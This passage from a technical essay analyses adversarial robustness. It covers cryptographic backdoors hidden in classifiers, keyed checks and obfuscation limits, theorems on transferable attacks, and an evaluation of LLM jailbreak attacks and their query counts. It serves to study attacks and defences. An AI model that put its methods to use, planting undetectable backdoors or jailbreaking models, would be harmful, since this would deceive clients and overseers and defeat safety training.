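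Now put F_K back. If some efficient attack found correct tags noticeably more often with F_K than with a random function, anyone could use it to tell the two apart. They would build the classifier around an unknown function, run the attack and see whether it found a correct tag. By assumption no efficient test can do this, so the two success rates differ by at most a negligible amount, which cryptographers call the advantage (Adv). The attacker can still exploit any errors that f₀ already had. If V₀ is the true vulnerability of f₀ and q is the number of queries per image, then

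B* ≤ V₀ + (q + 1)/2⁶⁴ + Adv.

One of the digit classifiers that Tjeng and colleagues checked exactly was vulnerable on 4.38% of test images at ε = 0.1, which lets each pixel change by up to 25 levels. With the keyed check added, a white-box attacker would succeed on at least the other 95.62%. A black-box attacker with a billion queries per image could not exceed 4.38% by more than a negligible amount. At least 91 percentage points of the gap would then come from access to the weights alone.

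This limit applies to every efficient method, including those not yet invented. It depends on how many queries the attacker can make, since one who could try all 2⁶⁴ tags would always succeed. A 50% chance of success on one image takes about 2⁶³ queries, or some 290,000 years at a million queries per second. Each extra bit in the tag doubles that time and requires the white-box attacker to change at most one more pixel.

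The proof assumes that pseudorandom functions exist. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would settle whether P equals NP. In practice, cryptographers build such functions from ciphers like AES, which have withstood decades of attack.

A gap this large is possible without the assumption. The developer could replace F_K(r) with one fixed, random 64-bit password, and the bound of (q + 1)/2⁶⁴ would hold even against attackers with unlimited computing power. But a single leaked adversarial example would reveal the password, which works on every image. With a pseudorandom function, leaked examples are of no practical use. Three of them contain 192 bits of tags, which is normally enough to determine a 128-bit key in principle, but nobody knows a feasible way to compute the key.

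Standard white-box attacks would miss the added errors too. Pixel values alternate between odd and even from one level to the next, so the gradient contains no information about the correct tag. AutoAttack's success rate would probably be no higher than V₀. A researcher who compared it with a good black-box attack could then measure almost no gap on a classifier where the true gap exceeds 90 points.

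### Planted backdoors

Goldwasser and colleagues studied similar constructions for a different purpose. They consider a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client and hides a backdoor in it, a secret way to change any input's label by altering the input slightly. For example, a bank might hire the company to train a model that approves loans. The company could then sell applicants small changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

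Their simplest backdoor is close to the keyed classifier. The company divides the input's coordinates into n groups, where n might be 2,048, and picks a random bit for each group. The bit determines whether the number of non-negative coordinates in that group must be odd or even, and the backdoor opens when every group meets its requirement. Any given input does this by chance with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but someone who knows the bits can make any input open the backdoor by flipping the sign of at most one coordinate per group. One more coordinate then sets the label. As with the fixed password, this needs no cryptographic assumption, and anyone who reads the weights can use the backdoor.

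The main construction in Goldwasser and colleagues replaces the random bits with a digital signature scheme. The scheme has a signing key, which produces a valid signature for any message, and a verification key, which only checks signatures. The backdoored classifier treats one part of its input as a message and another as a signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier returns whatever label the message specifies. Otherwise it behaves like the original.

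The weights contain the verification key but not the signing key. Someone who reads them can see that the classifier checks signatures, but still can't produce a valid one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even with the full weights, no efficient method can find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. So neither white-box nor black-box attackers can efficiently find such an input without the signing key. If signatures are n bits long, the key holder can choose the label of any input by changing at most n + 1 of its bits.

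The keyed classifier separates attackers by access because the same secret key both checks and produces tags. The network checks a tag by computing the correct one, so anyone who can watch the computation learns the correct tag. Signatures, by contrast, are easy to check but hard to produce without the secret key.

In another construction, the weights don't even reveal that a backdoor exists. It uses networks with one hidden layer, whose units compute cos(2π(g·x + b)) for directions g that are normally random and that training never changes. The company picks a secret vector k and chooses every g so that g·k is very close to an odd multiple of ½. Adding k to an input then shifts each cosine by about an odd number of half turns, which reverses the sign of every hidden unit and so the label. Telling these directions from random ones is as hard as certain lattice problems, which cryptographers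 believe even quantum computers can't solve efficiently. But anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k.

| Construction | Queries reveal the errors | Weights reveal the errors | One planted error can expose the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed password | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keyed pseudorandom function | No | Yes | No |
| Signature backdoor | No | No | No |
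| Secret vector in random directions | No | No | Yes |

All entries assume that attackers can make only a feasible number of queries and do a feasible amount of computation. Only the first two constructions create a gap between white-box and black-box attackers.

### Robustness that rests on limited computation

Signatures can also protect a classifier. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, start with any classifier that has many adversarial examples but few ordinary errors. They change the task so that every genuine input arrives with a signature and the matching verification key. The new classifier labels an input only if its signature is valid, and otherwise rejects it as tampered with.

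An attacker who alters the content needs a new signature for it, which nobody can feasibly forge. The input stores the verification key in an error-correcting code, so swapping in the attacker's own key would take more changes than the attacker's budget allows. An attacker with unlimited computing power can try every possible signature. Because signatures are short, the forged input stays close to the original and counts as an adversarial example.

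In this construction V is high, but every attacker with realistic computing power has a low success rate. The classifier contains no secret, so seeing its weights doesn't help. A large difference between V and the best feasible black-box rate therefore isn't always due to lack of access, and using V in place of W could make access look far more important than it is.

The classifier doesn't need the option to reject inputs. Garg and colleagues also construct a task on which it must always choose one of two labels. An attacker with limited computation almost never succeeds, while one with unlimited computation succeeds about half the time.

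They also prove a converse. If computational limits lower an attacker's success rate in this way, and someone can efficiently generate the task's inputs, then one can generate logic puzzles that almost always have a solution but that no efficient method can solve. This kind of robustness therefore requires hard problems much like those cryptography depends on. The fixed password doesn't contradict this, because it stops attackers who lack information, and an attacker who knew the password would need hardly any computation.

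### Scrambling the weights

A developer might try to remove the white-box attacker's advantage by obfuscating the network, which means rewriting it so that it gives the same answers but nobody can understand its weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses obfuscation to hide a planted secret that, as the paper points out, anyone inspecting the network could otherwise see. If developers could obfuscate every classifier this way, an attacker with the weights would never have an advantage over one with unlimited queries.

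Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, proved that no general method can achieve this. An ideal obfuscator would turn any program into one whose code reveals nothing beyond what an efficient attacker could learn by running it on chosen inputs. Their counterexample starts with two programs that share two long random strings, a and b:

- C returns b if its input is a, and 0 otherwise.
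- D takes another program as its input, runs it on a, and returns 1 if the result is b.

Someone who has the code for both C and D can run D on C's code, and D returns 1. D only runs C, so this works no matter how thoroughly a developer has scrambled C's code. If the developer had replaced C with a program that always returns 0, D would return 0 instead. Someone with the code can therefore tell the two cases apart, which an attacker limited to queries can't do without guessing one of the long strings. Barak and colleagues complete the argument by combining the two programs into one.

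They then build a family of programs with a stronger property, assuming that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. One can quickly reconstruct the original source of any program in the family from any efficient code that computes the same function. No efficient method can do this from queries to a randomly chosen program in the family, except with negligible probability.

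A classifier can inherit this property. Let P be a random program from the family. The classifier runs P on marked inputs that look nothing like photographs, and returns P's output as a label. It classifies photographs normally unless their lowest-order bits spell out P's source code, in which case it errs. Anyone who has code for the classifier, however scrambled, also has code for P and can reconstruct P's source, then copy it into any photograph with enough pixels to hold it. Queries don't reveal the source, so for this classifier the gap between black-box and white-box attacks remains however the weights are disguised.

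Under widely believed assumptions, the impossibility result holds even for threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers. These are essentially shallow neural networks whose units output 0 or 1, so restricting the developer to neural networks doesn't avoid the problem. But Barak and colleagues describe their counterexample as "somewhat contrived" and leave open whether obfuscation is possible for narrower classes of useful programs. The keyed classifier might belong to such a class. A scrambled version would have to check tags without exposing the correct one, and the theorem doesn't show this is impossible.

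### Whether ordinary training produces such errors

The keyed classifier is a counterexample to the claim that better optimisation can always close the gap. But a developer has to build the keyed check on purpose, and the proof gives no reason to think ordinary training would produce one.

Gradient descent is unlikely to create a tag check, because training images practically never carry a correct tag and the check therefore has no effect on the training loss. Goldwasser and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why further training usually leaves a planted signature check in place. The gradient for the weights inside the check is zero on inputs without a valid signature.

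The errors of trained networks also differ from keyed errors. Two classifiers with different keys would share a given planted error with a probability of about 1 in 2⁶⁴, but attacks often transfer between separately trained networks. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, call this transferability one of the most surprising features of adversarial attacks, since different models could have had entirely different weaknesses. Attackers can also use a trained network's scores to find its errors, as Square Attack does, but scores would not help them against the keyed check.

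Researchers who recover weights from queries have compared neural networks with ciphers, which also alternate linear layers with simple nonlinear steps. Ito and colleagues (2025) say the crucial difference is that ReLU networks are piecewise linear, which is a key reason weight recovery is feasible. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2020 that cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand chosen queries, so it would be very surprising if neural networks withstood them by accident. However, these arguments concern recovering the weights, and errors could be hard to find even in a network whose general structure is easy to learn.

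The rarely switching units that Ito and colleagues found may be the closest thing to a hidden switch in a trained network, but nobody appears to have shown that many adversarial examples depend on them.

The gap on adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers fits a mild version of the hidden-error explanation. Errors that each take about a million queries to find can escape an attacker with 10,000 queries, even without cryptographic protection. Robust surrogates raised the best black-box success rate on Swin-L without any new access to the target, so the errors that earlier attacks missed cannot all have been cryptographically protected. Garg and colleagues leave open whether a practical task such as image classification can have errors that no feasible attack can find.

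## Whether more computation can replace access

A blind attacker, who has neither a model's weights nor the ability to query it, may have far more computing power than the people who trained it. That power doesn't help if the model's errors depend on a secret, such as a planted password. But a task may be hard in a way that makes every model for it fail on the same kind of input. An attacker with enough computation might then find such inputs without access to any model.

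Suppose that for every model anyone could build for a task, some attacker who sees that model can fool it. The attack may differ from model to model. Gluch and colleagues ask when a single attack must exist that fools all the models, and how much more computation it needs.

### A contest between attacker and defender

The contest begins with a task drawn at random from a known family. A task consists of inputs and their correct answers, and drawing it at random means neither side can have the answers built in. Both sides can collect labelled examples. The attacker then submits any input, with no perturbation budget, and the defender answers it and may also flag it as suspicious. Gluch and colleagues measure computation by the number of logic gates in the circuit that performs it, which is roughly the number of elementary steps.

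A transferable attack is a single procedure that produces inputs without seeing any model. It has to beat every defender up to a stated size, including defenders who do all their computing after the input arrives. It beats a defender if the defender often answers its inputs incorrectly and flags them about as often as ordinary ones. The attacker could easily meet the first condition alone by sending a bizarre input that nobody can answer, or the second alone by forwarding an ordinary input.

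An adversarial defence is a published model and a rule for flagging inputs. The attacker can read both, but not the random numbers the defender drew for the rule. Against every attacker up to a stated size, either the model must answer mostly correctly or the rule must flag the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate from ordinary inputs.

An active defence also publishes a model and a rule, but computes its answer after it has seen the input.

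A task without a transferable attack may still lack an adversarial defence, because each attack might fail against some defender while no single defender withstands every attack.

### Classification

In a classification task every input has exactly one correct label. Gluch and colleagues prove that one side can then always win if it has roughly the square of the other side's computation. Suppose that circuits of size about √S can learn the task. At least one of the following then exists:

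- a transferable attack of size O(S) that beats every defender of size o(√S), or
- an adversarial defence of size O(S) that withstands every attacker of size o(√S).

O(S) means at most a constant multiple of S, and o(√S) means a size that becomes negligible compared with √S as S grows. Both can exist for the same task because in each case the winner has far more computation than the loser.

If S is 10¹², √S is a million. The precise theorem divides √S by logarithms, which I take to base 2 here, and then requires a learner of about 6,300 gates. Either one attack of around 10¹² gates, up to an unspecified constant, beats every defender of at most about 25,000 gates, or one defence of around 10¹² gates withstands every attacker of at most about 19,000 gates.

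The criteria for winning depend on the learner's error rate. Suppose it errs on less than 1% of ordinary inputs, with 99% confidence. The attack then wins if it makes every small defender err on at least 10% of the attacker's inputs while changing the rate of flags by less than one percentage point. The defence wins if it keeps errors under attack below 25% or produces flag rates that differ by at least 0.005 percentage points. If the rule flagged about half of all inputs, a defender would need hundreds of millions of them to distinguish such a small difference from chance.

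The proof treats the contest as a zero-sum game, represented by a table with a row for every attacker of size about √S and a column for every defender of similar size. Each entry is the defender's score, which combines the probability of a correct label with credit for flagging the attacker's inputs at a different rate from ordinary ones. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that such a game has a value. By choosing at random among its options with the right probabilities, the defender can keep its average score at or above this value, and the attacker can keep that score at or below it, whatever the other side does. Bose and colleagues used a similar argument for attacks within a perturbation budget, but without limiting either side's computation.

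The best random mixture of attackers may involve an astronomical number of circuits, too many to combine into one attack. Lipton and Young showed in 1994 that a small sample from the mixture is nearly as good. If k attackers are drawn from it, their average score against any one defender is close to the whole mixture's average, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially with k. So k has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of possible defenders. There are about 2^(s log s) circuits of size s, so about s log s attackers are enough. Combining them takes a circuit of size about s² log s, which is why the winner needs roughly the square of the loser's computation. For s = 25,000, the sample has about 365,000 attackers and nine billion gates in total, before constants and overheads.

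If the value of the game is low, a sample of attackers does well against every small defender, and together these attackers form a transferable attack. If the value is high, a sample of defenders does well against every small attacker. The defender turns this sample into a defence by training an ordinary classifier, publishing it and tossing a private coin. On heads, the defence flags whatever the sampled defenders flag. On tails, it flags inputs that the sampled defenders and the published classifier label differently. An attacker who fools the classifier but not the sampled defenders causes more disagreements than ordinary inputs do, which changes the flag rate.

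If a task has no defence of this kind, a blind attacker with about S computation beats every defender with less than about √S. Extra computation therefore replaces access, but only partly. Even models built with 10¹² gates lose to small attackers who have read them, whereas the blind attack is only guaranteed to beat much smaller defenders. With the 1% learner, attackers who have read the model raise the error rate to at least 25%, while the theorem guarantees the blind attack only 10%, so access could still add 15 percentage points or more.

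The theorem is also about tasks, not particular models. A classifier in which a developer has planted a keyed check is a bad defence, even if the task has a good one. The theorem doesn't give a blind attacker a way to find the planted errors, so W − B* can be as large as before for that classifier.

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) had already proved, in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, that every learnable classification task has a transferable attack, a defence or a watermark. A watermark lets a developer expose a stolen model with inputs that the thief gets wrong but someone who trained a model independently gets right. As noted in the newer paper, such a watermark can be turned into a transferable attack, so the older theorem also implies that every such task has an attack or a defence, but with weaker guarantees. For an attack that causes 10% errors, the older argument allows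 the flag rate to change by 80 percentage points, compared with 1 in the newer one. The older argument's defence allows up to 44% errors, compared with 25% in the newer one.

### A task for each side

Public-key encryption can be used to build a task on which access to the model barely helps an attacker. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. In this task, each ordinary input contains the public key, a visible bit and an encryption of the same bit. The correct label is the encrypted bit, so a model can label every ordinary input correctly by reading the visible bit.

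The attacker encrypts one random bit and puts another random bit beside it. No efficient defender can distinguish the result from an ordinary input, or guess its label correctly much more than half the time. The attacker needs no quadratic advantage here, because encrypting a bit takes far less work than breaking the encryption.

Against a model that is accurate on ordinary inputs, a blind attacker can do better by always setting the visible bit to the wrong answer. The model cannot detect the change, so it nearly always reports the visible bit, which is wrong. An attacker with the weights could hardly improve on that. The transferable attack uses a random bit instead because a defender who expected the bit to be wrong every time could give the opposite answer.

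Gluch and colleagues also show how to add encrypted bits to any classification task so that the enlarged task has a transferable attack. The labels of ordinary photographs, however, don't depend on encrypted bits.

On other tasks the defender wins, however much computing power the attacker has. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers, labelled by whether they are at or above an unknown threshold. The defender draws labelled examples, keeps them private and publishes a guess at the threshold. The defender then flags every number between the largest example below the true threshold and the smallest example at or above it. The published model can err only in that interval. If at most 3% of ordinary inputs fall there, an attacker who causes errors on 10% of inputs raises the flag rate by at least 7 percentage points.

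### Applying the theorem to photographs

Nobody knows which of the two alternatives holds for photographs. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* proves that any task with a transferable attack yields two kinds of input that are easy to generate and statistically very different, yet no efficient test within the stated size limit can tell them apart. A transferable attack on photographs would therefore need inputs that no such test could distinguish from ordinary pictures. High measured transfer rates do not show that such inputs exist, because a perturbation can fool many classifiers and still be easy to detect.

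The inputs also differ from those in the experiments. In a transferable attack, the attacker can choose which pictures to use, so an attacker who must alter one particular photograph by at most ε may fail even if a transferable attack exists. A transferable attack might even use unaltered photographs that most models get wrong, provided no defender could tell that someone had selected them. The theorem therefore gives no value for B* at any perturbation budget. The definitions allow the attacker to submit a batch of inputs, but Gluch and colleagues state the classification result for one input at a time.

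The sizes are a further obstacle. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 1.2 million bits, for which the theorem's conditions require S to be at least about 4 × 10¹⁵. If a defender uses 10¹⁸ operations, the square is 10³⁶, which would take a computer performing 10¹⁸ operations per second about 30 billion years. The result is also asymptotic. At every large enough input length there is an attack or a defence, but which one may change with the length, so the theorem guarantees only that one of the two exists for about half of all lengths in the long run.

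The proof also doesn't offer a practical way to find the attack. In the game for defenders of 25,000 gates, the number of possible circuits has roughly 110,000 digits. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* suggests a rule of thumb: defenders should use T² computation against an attacker with T, and treat failure as evidence that a transferable attack exists. That evidence is weak if the defender has tried only a few methods, because there may be a good defence that nobody knows how to construct.

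### A generative task with neither

The proof for classification fails when an input can have several correct answers, as in most generative tasks. Two correct answers can differ, so a disagreement no longer indicates an error. Gluch and colleagues construct such a task that has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence when the stronger side's advantage is slightly less than quadratic.

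The task uses a long computation that running parts in parallel can't speed up much. Each input is a checkpoint, which gives the state of the computation after ℓ steps and a short proof that the state is right. A correct answer is any checkpoint at least √ℓ steps further on. Half of the inputs are encrypted in a form that lets a model compute an encrypted answer but doesn't reveal ℓ. In ordinary inputs, each extra step halves a checkpoint's probability, so ℓ is usually small and exceeds 40 only about once in a trillion inputs.

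Let S be 10¹² again, and ignore constants and overheads. A defender who spends 10¹² steps on training can publish a model that stores checkpoints up to about step 10¹². This model answers ordinary inputs almost perfectly, but an attacker who has it can do the following:

1. Start from an early checkpoint, encrypt it and run the model on it.
2. Decrypt the answer, check its proof and use it as the next input.
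3. Repeat until the model fails. Since each correct answer is at least √ℓ steps further on, about two million answers are enough to reach step 10¹².
4. Submit a new encryption of the checkpoint on which the model failed. Half of the time, submit an ordinary unencrypted input instead, to match the usual mixture.

The encryption hides how late the checkpoint is, so the flagging rule cannot use that information, and the model is wrong on at least about 25% of the submissions. If running the model once takes 10,000 steps, the whole attack takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ steps, far fewer than training takes.

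An active defender can answer without having stored the right checkpoint. It continues the computation from the checkpoint in the input for another √ℓ steps, working on the encrypted version if necessary. At step 10¹² this takes a million steps. An attacker with around 10¹² steps cannot produce a checkpoint far beyond that point, so the defender never needs many more than a million steps to answer. No attack of size O(S) fools this defender, so no transferable attack of that size exists.

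The defender's disadvantage is less than quadratic because the computation may allow some speed-up. The active defender needs about S^(1/(2η)) steps, where η is between ½ and 1 and is closer to 1 for computations that are harder to speed up. With η = 0.9, that is about 4.6 million steps, compared with one million at η = 1.

The proof relies on unproven cryptographic assumptions. It requires computations that parallel processing can't speed up much, short proofs that can be extended one step at a time, and identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data and ties each decryption key to an identity. The attacker can read the model's encrypted answers using keys included in the labelled examples.

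Below the quadratic gap, an attacker has no general way to substitute computation for access. An attacker who can see a fixed model for this task can always defeat it with modest computation. Without that access, no attack that takes about S steps beats every defender that uses somewhat more than √S steps. But these two results concern different defenders, as the table shows for S = 10¹².

| Attacker | Defender | Attacker's steps | Result |
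|---|---|---|---|
| Has the fixed model | Fixed model trained with 10¹² steps | About 2 × 10¹⁰ | Attack succeeds |
| Blind | Fixed model with checkpoints up to step 10¹² | Just over 10¹² | Attack succeeds |
| Blind | Active defender | About 10¹² | Attack fails |
| Has the published model | Active defender | About 10¹² | Attack fails |

In the second row, the blind attacker runs the computation a little further than the defender did and submits the encrypted result. Computation does replace access there, but the attack needs about 50 times as much of it. Seeing the published model doesn't help against the active defender either, so no single defender in the task resists blind attackers of size S but loses to informed ones of the same size.

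The attack on fixed models also uses only their answers, not their weights, so a black-box attacker could run it with a few million queries, or somewhat more if they repeat each test. The saving in computation on this task therefore comes from being able to query the model.

Gluch and colleagues construct a second task in which fresh data replaces extra computation. On this task, no fixed model trained on a million examples is safe, but an active defender who draws about 4,000 new examples after seeing the input can withstand the attack.

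Active defences have no comparable advantage in classification. The defender can run the extra computation inside the flagging rule and flag any input where the result differs from the published model's output, which gives an adversarial defence of about the same total size. Gluch and colleagues cite tests by Croce, Gowal and others (2022) of defences that do extra work on each input. None of these defences improved on fixed ones once the attacks were adapted to them, although all of them increased the computation needed to run the model.

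Researchers don't yet know whether every generative task has an attack or a defence when one side has a quadratic or larger polynomial computational advantage, or whether a classification task can have neither when the advantage is smaller than quadratic. The classification question matters more for photographs, because an attacker may well have a hundred times the defender's computation but will hardly ever have the square of that amount.

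## Language models and the information in each answer

A language model reads text and writes a reply. Developers train most models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers try to write prompts, called jailbreaks, that make the model comply anyway. An attack succeeds when it produces a harmful reply, rather than a wrong label. Most studies set no limit on how far the prompt may depart from the original request, so the true vulnerability V is the share of harmful requests for which at least one permitted prompt works.

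A language model's reply can give an attacker far more information than a classifier's label does. Some services return only text, while others also return word probabilities or the model's written reasoning. Kaneko and Baldwin claim in *Bits Leaked per Query* that the amount of information in each reply determines the minimum number of queries any attacker needs.

### The claimed minimum

Let T be the property the attacker wants to know and Z everything that one query returns. The entropy H(T) measures the attacker's uncertainty about T in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information I is the average amount by which one answer reduces that uncertainty. If the attacker may fail with probability at most ε (in this section a failure rate, not a perturbation budget), the claimed minimum is

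N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I.

With ε = 0.001 and I = 0.01 bits per answer, the formula demands 997 queries.

Kaneko and Baldwin compared the formula with attacks on seven models: GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. They ran jailbreaks on all seven. On the OLMo and Llama models, they also tried to extract the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. The third task, called relearning, was run on the same five models and involved recovering articles that the researchers had trained the model to forget.

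The attacker saw the answer alone, the answer with logits (the scores behind the word probabilities), the answer with the model's reasoning, or all three. Each attack could make up to 2,000 queries. Attacks needed about a thousand queries with answers alone, about a hundred with logits, and a few dozen with visible reasoning.

If N is proportional to 1/I, a plot of log N against log I has a slope of −1. For adaptive attacks, which choose each query based on earlier replies, the average slopes on the seven models ranged from −0.97 to −1.03. For an attack that only paraphrased the request repeatedly, they ranged from −0.32 to 0.26.

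### Testing the formula on a yes/no secret

Suppose T is a yes/no secret, both answers are equally likely, and one query reveals it with certainty. Then I is 1 bit. For ε = 0.001, the formula requires ten queries, although one is enough.

The error lies in how the proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result that links uncertainty to mistakes. For a yes/no secret, an attacker who guesses wrongly with probability at most ε can have at most

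h(ε) = −ε·log₂ ε − (1 − ε)·log₂(1 − ε)

bits of uncertainty left. The answers must have removed the rest. If each removes at most I bits, then

N ≥ (H(T) − h(ε)) / I.

With H(T) = 1, ε = 0.001 and I = 1, the right side is 0.989, so the minimum is one query, as expected. The bound never exceeds H(T)/I, however small ε becomes.

The October 2025 version of the proof replaces h(ε) with the larger log₂(1/ε). That step is valid, but it gives N·I ≥ H(T) − log₂(1/ε), which in the example means N is at least about −9. Kaneko and Baldwin instead conclude that N·I ≥ log₂(1/ε), which doesn't follow.

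The formula is wrong as a minimum even when answers are noisy, although the number of queries can then grow with log(1/ε). Suppose each answer to a yes/no question is right 55% of the time, independently of the others. One answer then carries about 0.0072 bits, and the formula gives a minimum of about 1,380 queries for ε = 0.001. An attacker could repeat the question until one answer has come up 35 more times than the other. This fails less than once in a thousand times and takes about 350 queries on average. Even an attacker who must fix the number of queries in advance needs only about 950. The stopping rule is an example of the sequential test that Kaneko and Baldwin use to argue that attackers can reach the formula's minimum, and here it needs about a quarter of that many queries.

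For long secrets, the formula can instead underestimate the minimum. If the secret is 1,000 random bits and ε = 0.001, the version of Fano's inequality for many possible values gives a minimum of 998/I. The formula gives about 10/I, which is a valid lower bound but about a hundred times smaller.

Adaptive attackers cause a further problem, because the proof uses the value of I from before the attacker has learned anything. For example, a service might reveal a 100-bit password to anyone who names the right one of 1,024 code words, and also answer yes/no questions about the code word. An attacker can identify the code word with ten yes/no questions and get the password with an eleventh query. The initial value of I suggests about 100 queries, because at the start no query yields more than 1 bit on average, and a blind guess at the code word yields only about 0.1 bits.

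To fix this, I must be defined as the most information an answer can carry, regardless of what the attacker already knows. This maximum is called the channel's capacity. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) uses capacity to bound the total leakage over a conversation. It also gives the simpler rule that leaking H bits takes at least H/ℓ queries if each query leaks at most ℓ bits. It notes that one query may be enough if the model answers a direct question.

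### Learning a secret and causing a success

Even a correct bound on learning a secret, such as a hidden system prompt, does not limit jailbreaks, because a jailbreak only requires the attacker to send a prompt that works.

Suppose an attacker already knows that a prompt works 99.9% of the time, so one query gives a failure rate of 0.001. Because the result is almost certain beforehand, the reply carries only 0.0114 bits about whether the attempt succeeded. The formula therefore gives a requirement of 874 queries, even though one is enough. Conversely, an attacker who knows everything about a model still fails if no prompt gets a harmful reply from it.

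A valid bound has to include how well the attacker could do without any answers. Let s be the success rate of the best prompt chosen in advance, averaged over all the models that the target might be. Raising the success rate from s to 1 − ε requires information about the target, and a more general form of Fano's inequality gives

N ≥ [(1 − ε)·log₂(1/s) − h(ε)] / C,

where C is the most information about the target that one answer can carry and N counts the queries before the final attempt. This resembles Głuch and Urbanke's bound for classifiers. If the best advance prompt works on one target in a thousand and the attacker wants 90% success, the numerator is about 8.5 bits, so at 1 bit per answer the attacker needs nine queries.

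A language model's reply can carry much more than 1 bit. Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 100-token reply can carry up to about 1,660 bits. With C that large, the bound falls below one query even if s is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Real replies surely reveal less about how to attack the model than their length allows, but we would have to prove how much less to get a useful minimum number of queries.

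### What the query counts support

In the jailbreak experiments, a moderation tool computes the label T from the model's reply, so the reply alone determines T. The attacker sees the reply at every level of disclosure, so the true mutual information is always h(p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Logits or visible reasoning cannot add to it.

Kaneko and Baldwin nevertheless report higher values of I when the attacker sees more. They estimated I with a neural network trained to identify which signals and success labels belong together, which gives a lower limit on the true value. The estimate can rise because a different share of attempts succeeds or because the label becomes easier for the network to predict. Neither change means that the attacker has received more information about T.

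A slope near −1 is also weak evidence that attackers use the leaked information. Consider an attacker who learns nothing and simply repeats independent attempts, each with success probability p. The number of attempts needed is

N = ln(1/ε) / −ln(1 − p).

The slope of this N plotted against I = h(p) averages about −1.2 as p rises from 0.1% to 3%. The attacker's N also stays above the claimed minimum whenever p is below one half. Kaneko and Baldwin found no adaptive attack below their minimum, but many attackers who ignore the replies would also stay above it.

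The fitted slopes are also surprisingly close to −1. For the smallest OLMo 2 model, tests of whether the slope differs from −1 gave p-values of 0.978 or higher on all three tasks. Even if the true slope were exactly −1 and the scatter random, three independent tests would all give p-values that high only about once in 100,000 cases. The table may describe its p-values incorrectly.

One of the two adaptive attacks was greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which normally needs the model's weights. Kaneko and Baldwin also ran it on GPT-4o-mini, whose weights are secret, by using token probabilities in place of gradients. When the service didn't return these probabilities, they estimated them from sampled replies. Trying every token at just one position in the prompt would far exceed the 2,000-query cap, so their version must have tried only a short list of candidates or counted queries differently.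 The experiments compare black-box attackers that receive different kinds of feedback, and they do not provide a white-box success rate.

Attacks with access to logits need fewer queries, perhaps partly because they do not have to estimate probabilities by sampling. Estimating a probability near 50% with a typical error of five percentage points takes about 100 sampled replies, whereas a service that returns logits provides the probability in one reply.

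Even without the theorem, the measurements show that logits reduced the number of queries about tenfold for the attacks tested, and that visible reasoning reduced it further. But each count applies only to a particular attack, so a better attack with the same access might need far fewer queries.

Kaneko and Baldwin also made the models' replies less random, for example by lowering the temperature setting from 1.0 to 0.3, and found that attacks then needed more queries. They attribute this to reduced leakage. A simpler explanation is that an attacker who repeats a prompt is less likely to get an unusual reply when replies are less random.

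### The same models with and without access

To measure the effect of access itself, researchers have to run both black-box and white-box attacks on the same models. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) compares 16 black-box and four white-box attacks on five open models, using the same 100 harmful requests. Another language model judged whether each reply was harmful. The table gives the share of requests that received a harmful reply.

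| Model | No attack | Average black-box attack | Average white-box attack | Best black-box attack | Best white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 55.2% | 24.8% | 48.3% | 71.0% | 81.1% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 52.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 85.0% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% | 39.4% | 55.0% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Phi-4-instruct | 18.0% | 29.5% | 30.4% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 44.0% | 30.7% | 97.0% | 78.0% |

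The best white-box attack beat the best black-box attack by 1 to 11 percentage points on four models and trailed it by 19 on Qwen3-8B. Averaged over the five models, the best success rates were 86.8% for white-box attacks and 84.6% for black-box attacks, a gap of about 2 points.

Sampling error alone could account for a difference that small. With 100 requests, a measured rate of 80% has a standard error of 4 points. The attacks' success rates also vary between runs. GPTFUZZER, the best black-box attack on all five models, succeeded on 90% of the requests to Llama-3.1-8B in the main experiment and on 100% in each of three repeat runs, a higher rate than the best white-box attack achieved.

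GPTFUZZER had an average success rate of 84.6% with at most ten queries per request and access only to the replies. An attacker who sees only answers therefore doesn't always need close to a thousand queries, although the models and the way of judging success differ from those in *Bits Leaked per Query*.

The white-box success rates are weak evidence about how useful gradients are. IFSJ, the best white-box attack on the first four models in the table, uses logits, so an attacker could run it without the weights if a service returned the logits it needs. AutoDAN, the best on Qwen3-8B, is a genetic algorithm that also relies on the model's probabilities. The two attacks that follow gradients, COLD and GCG, did worst, with average success rates of 27.8% and 8.2%, compared with 72.2% for IFSJ and 60.9% for AutoDAN.

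Sending the original requests unchanged produced harmful replies 36.0% of the time. An attacker with the weights could also do this, so GCG's result was at least 27.8 points below the best possible with the same access. GCG turned a harmless reply into a harmful one on 3.8% of requests and a harmful reply into a harmless one on 31.7%. The GCG run may have been too short, because it logged an average of 16.4 calls per request, compared with 165.7 for AutoDAN, though different attacks may count calls differently.

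Several black-box attacks also lowered the rate of harmful replies. Hong and colleagues found that the small open models often failed to understand rewritten requests that they would have answered in their original form. A low success rate can therefore mean that the attack confused the model. An attacker could avoid this by sending the original request first and using the attack only if the model refuses. For GPTFUZZER, this would raise the average rate from 84.6% to about 88%.

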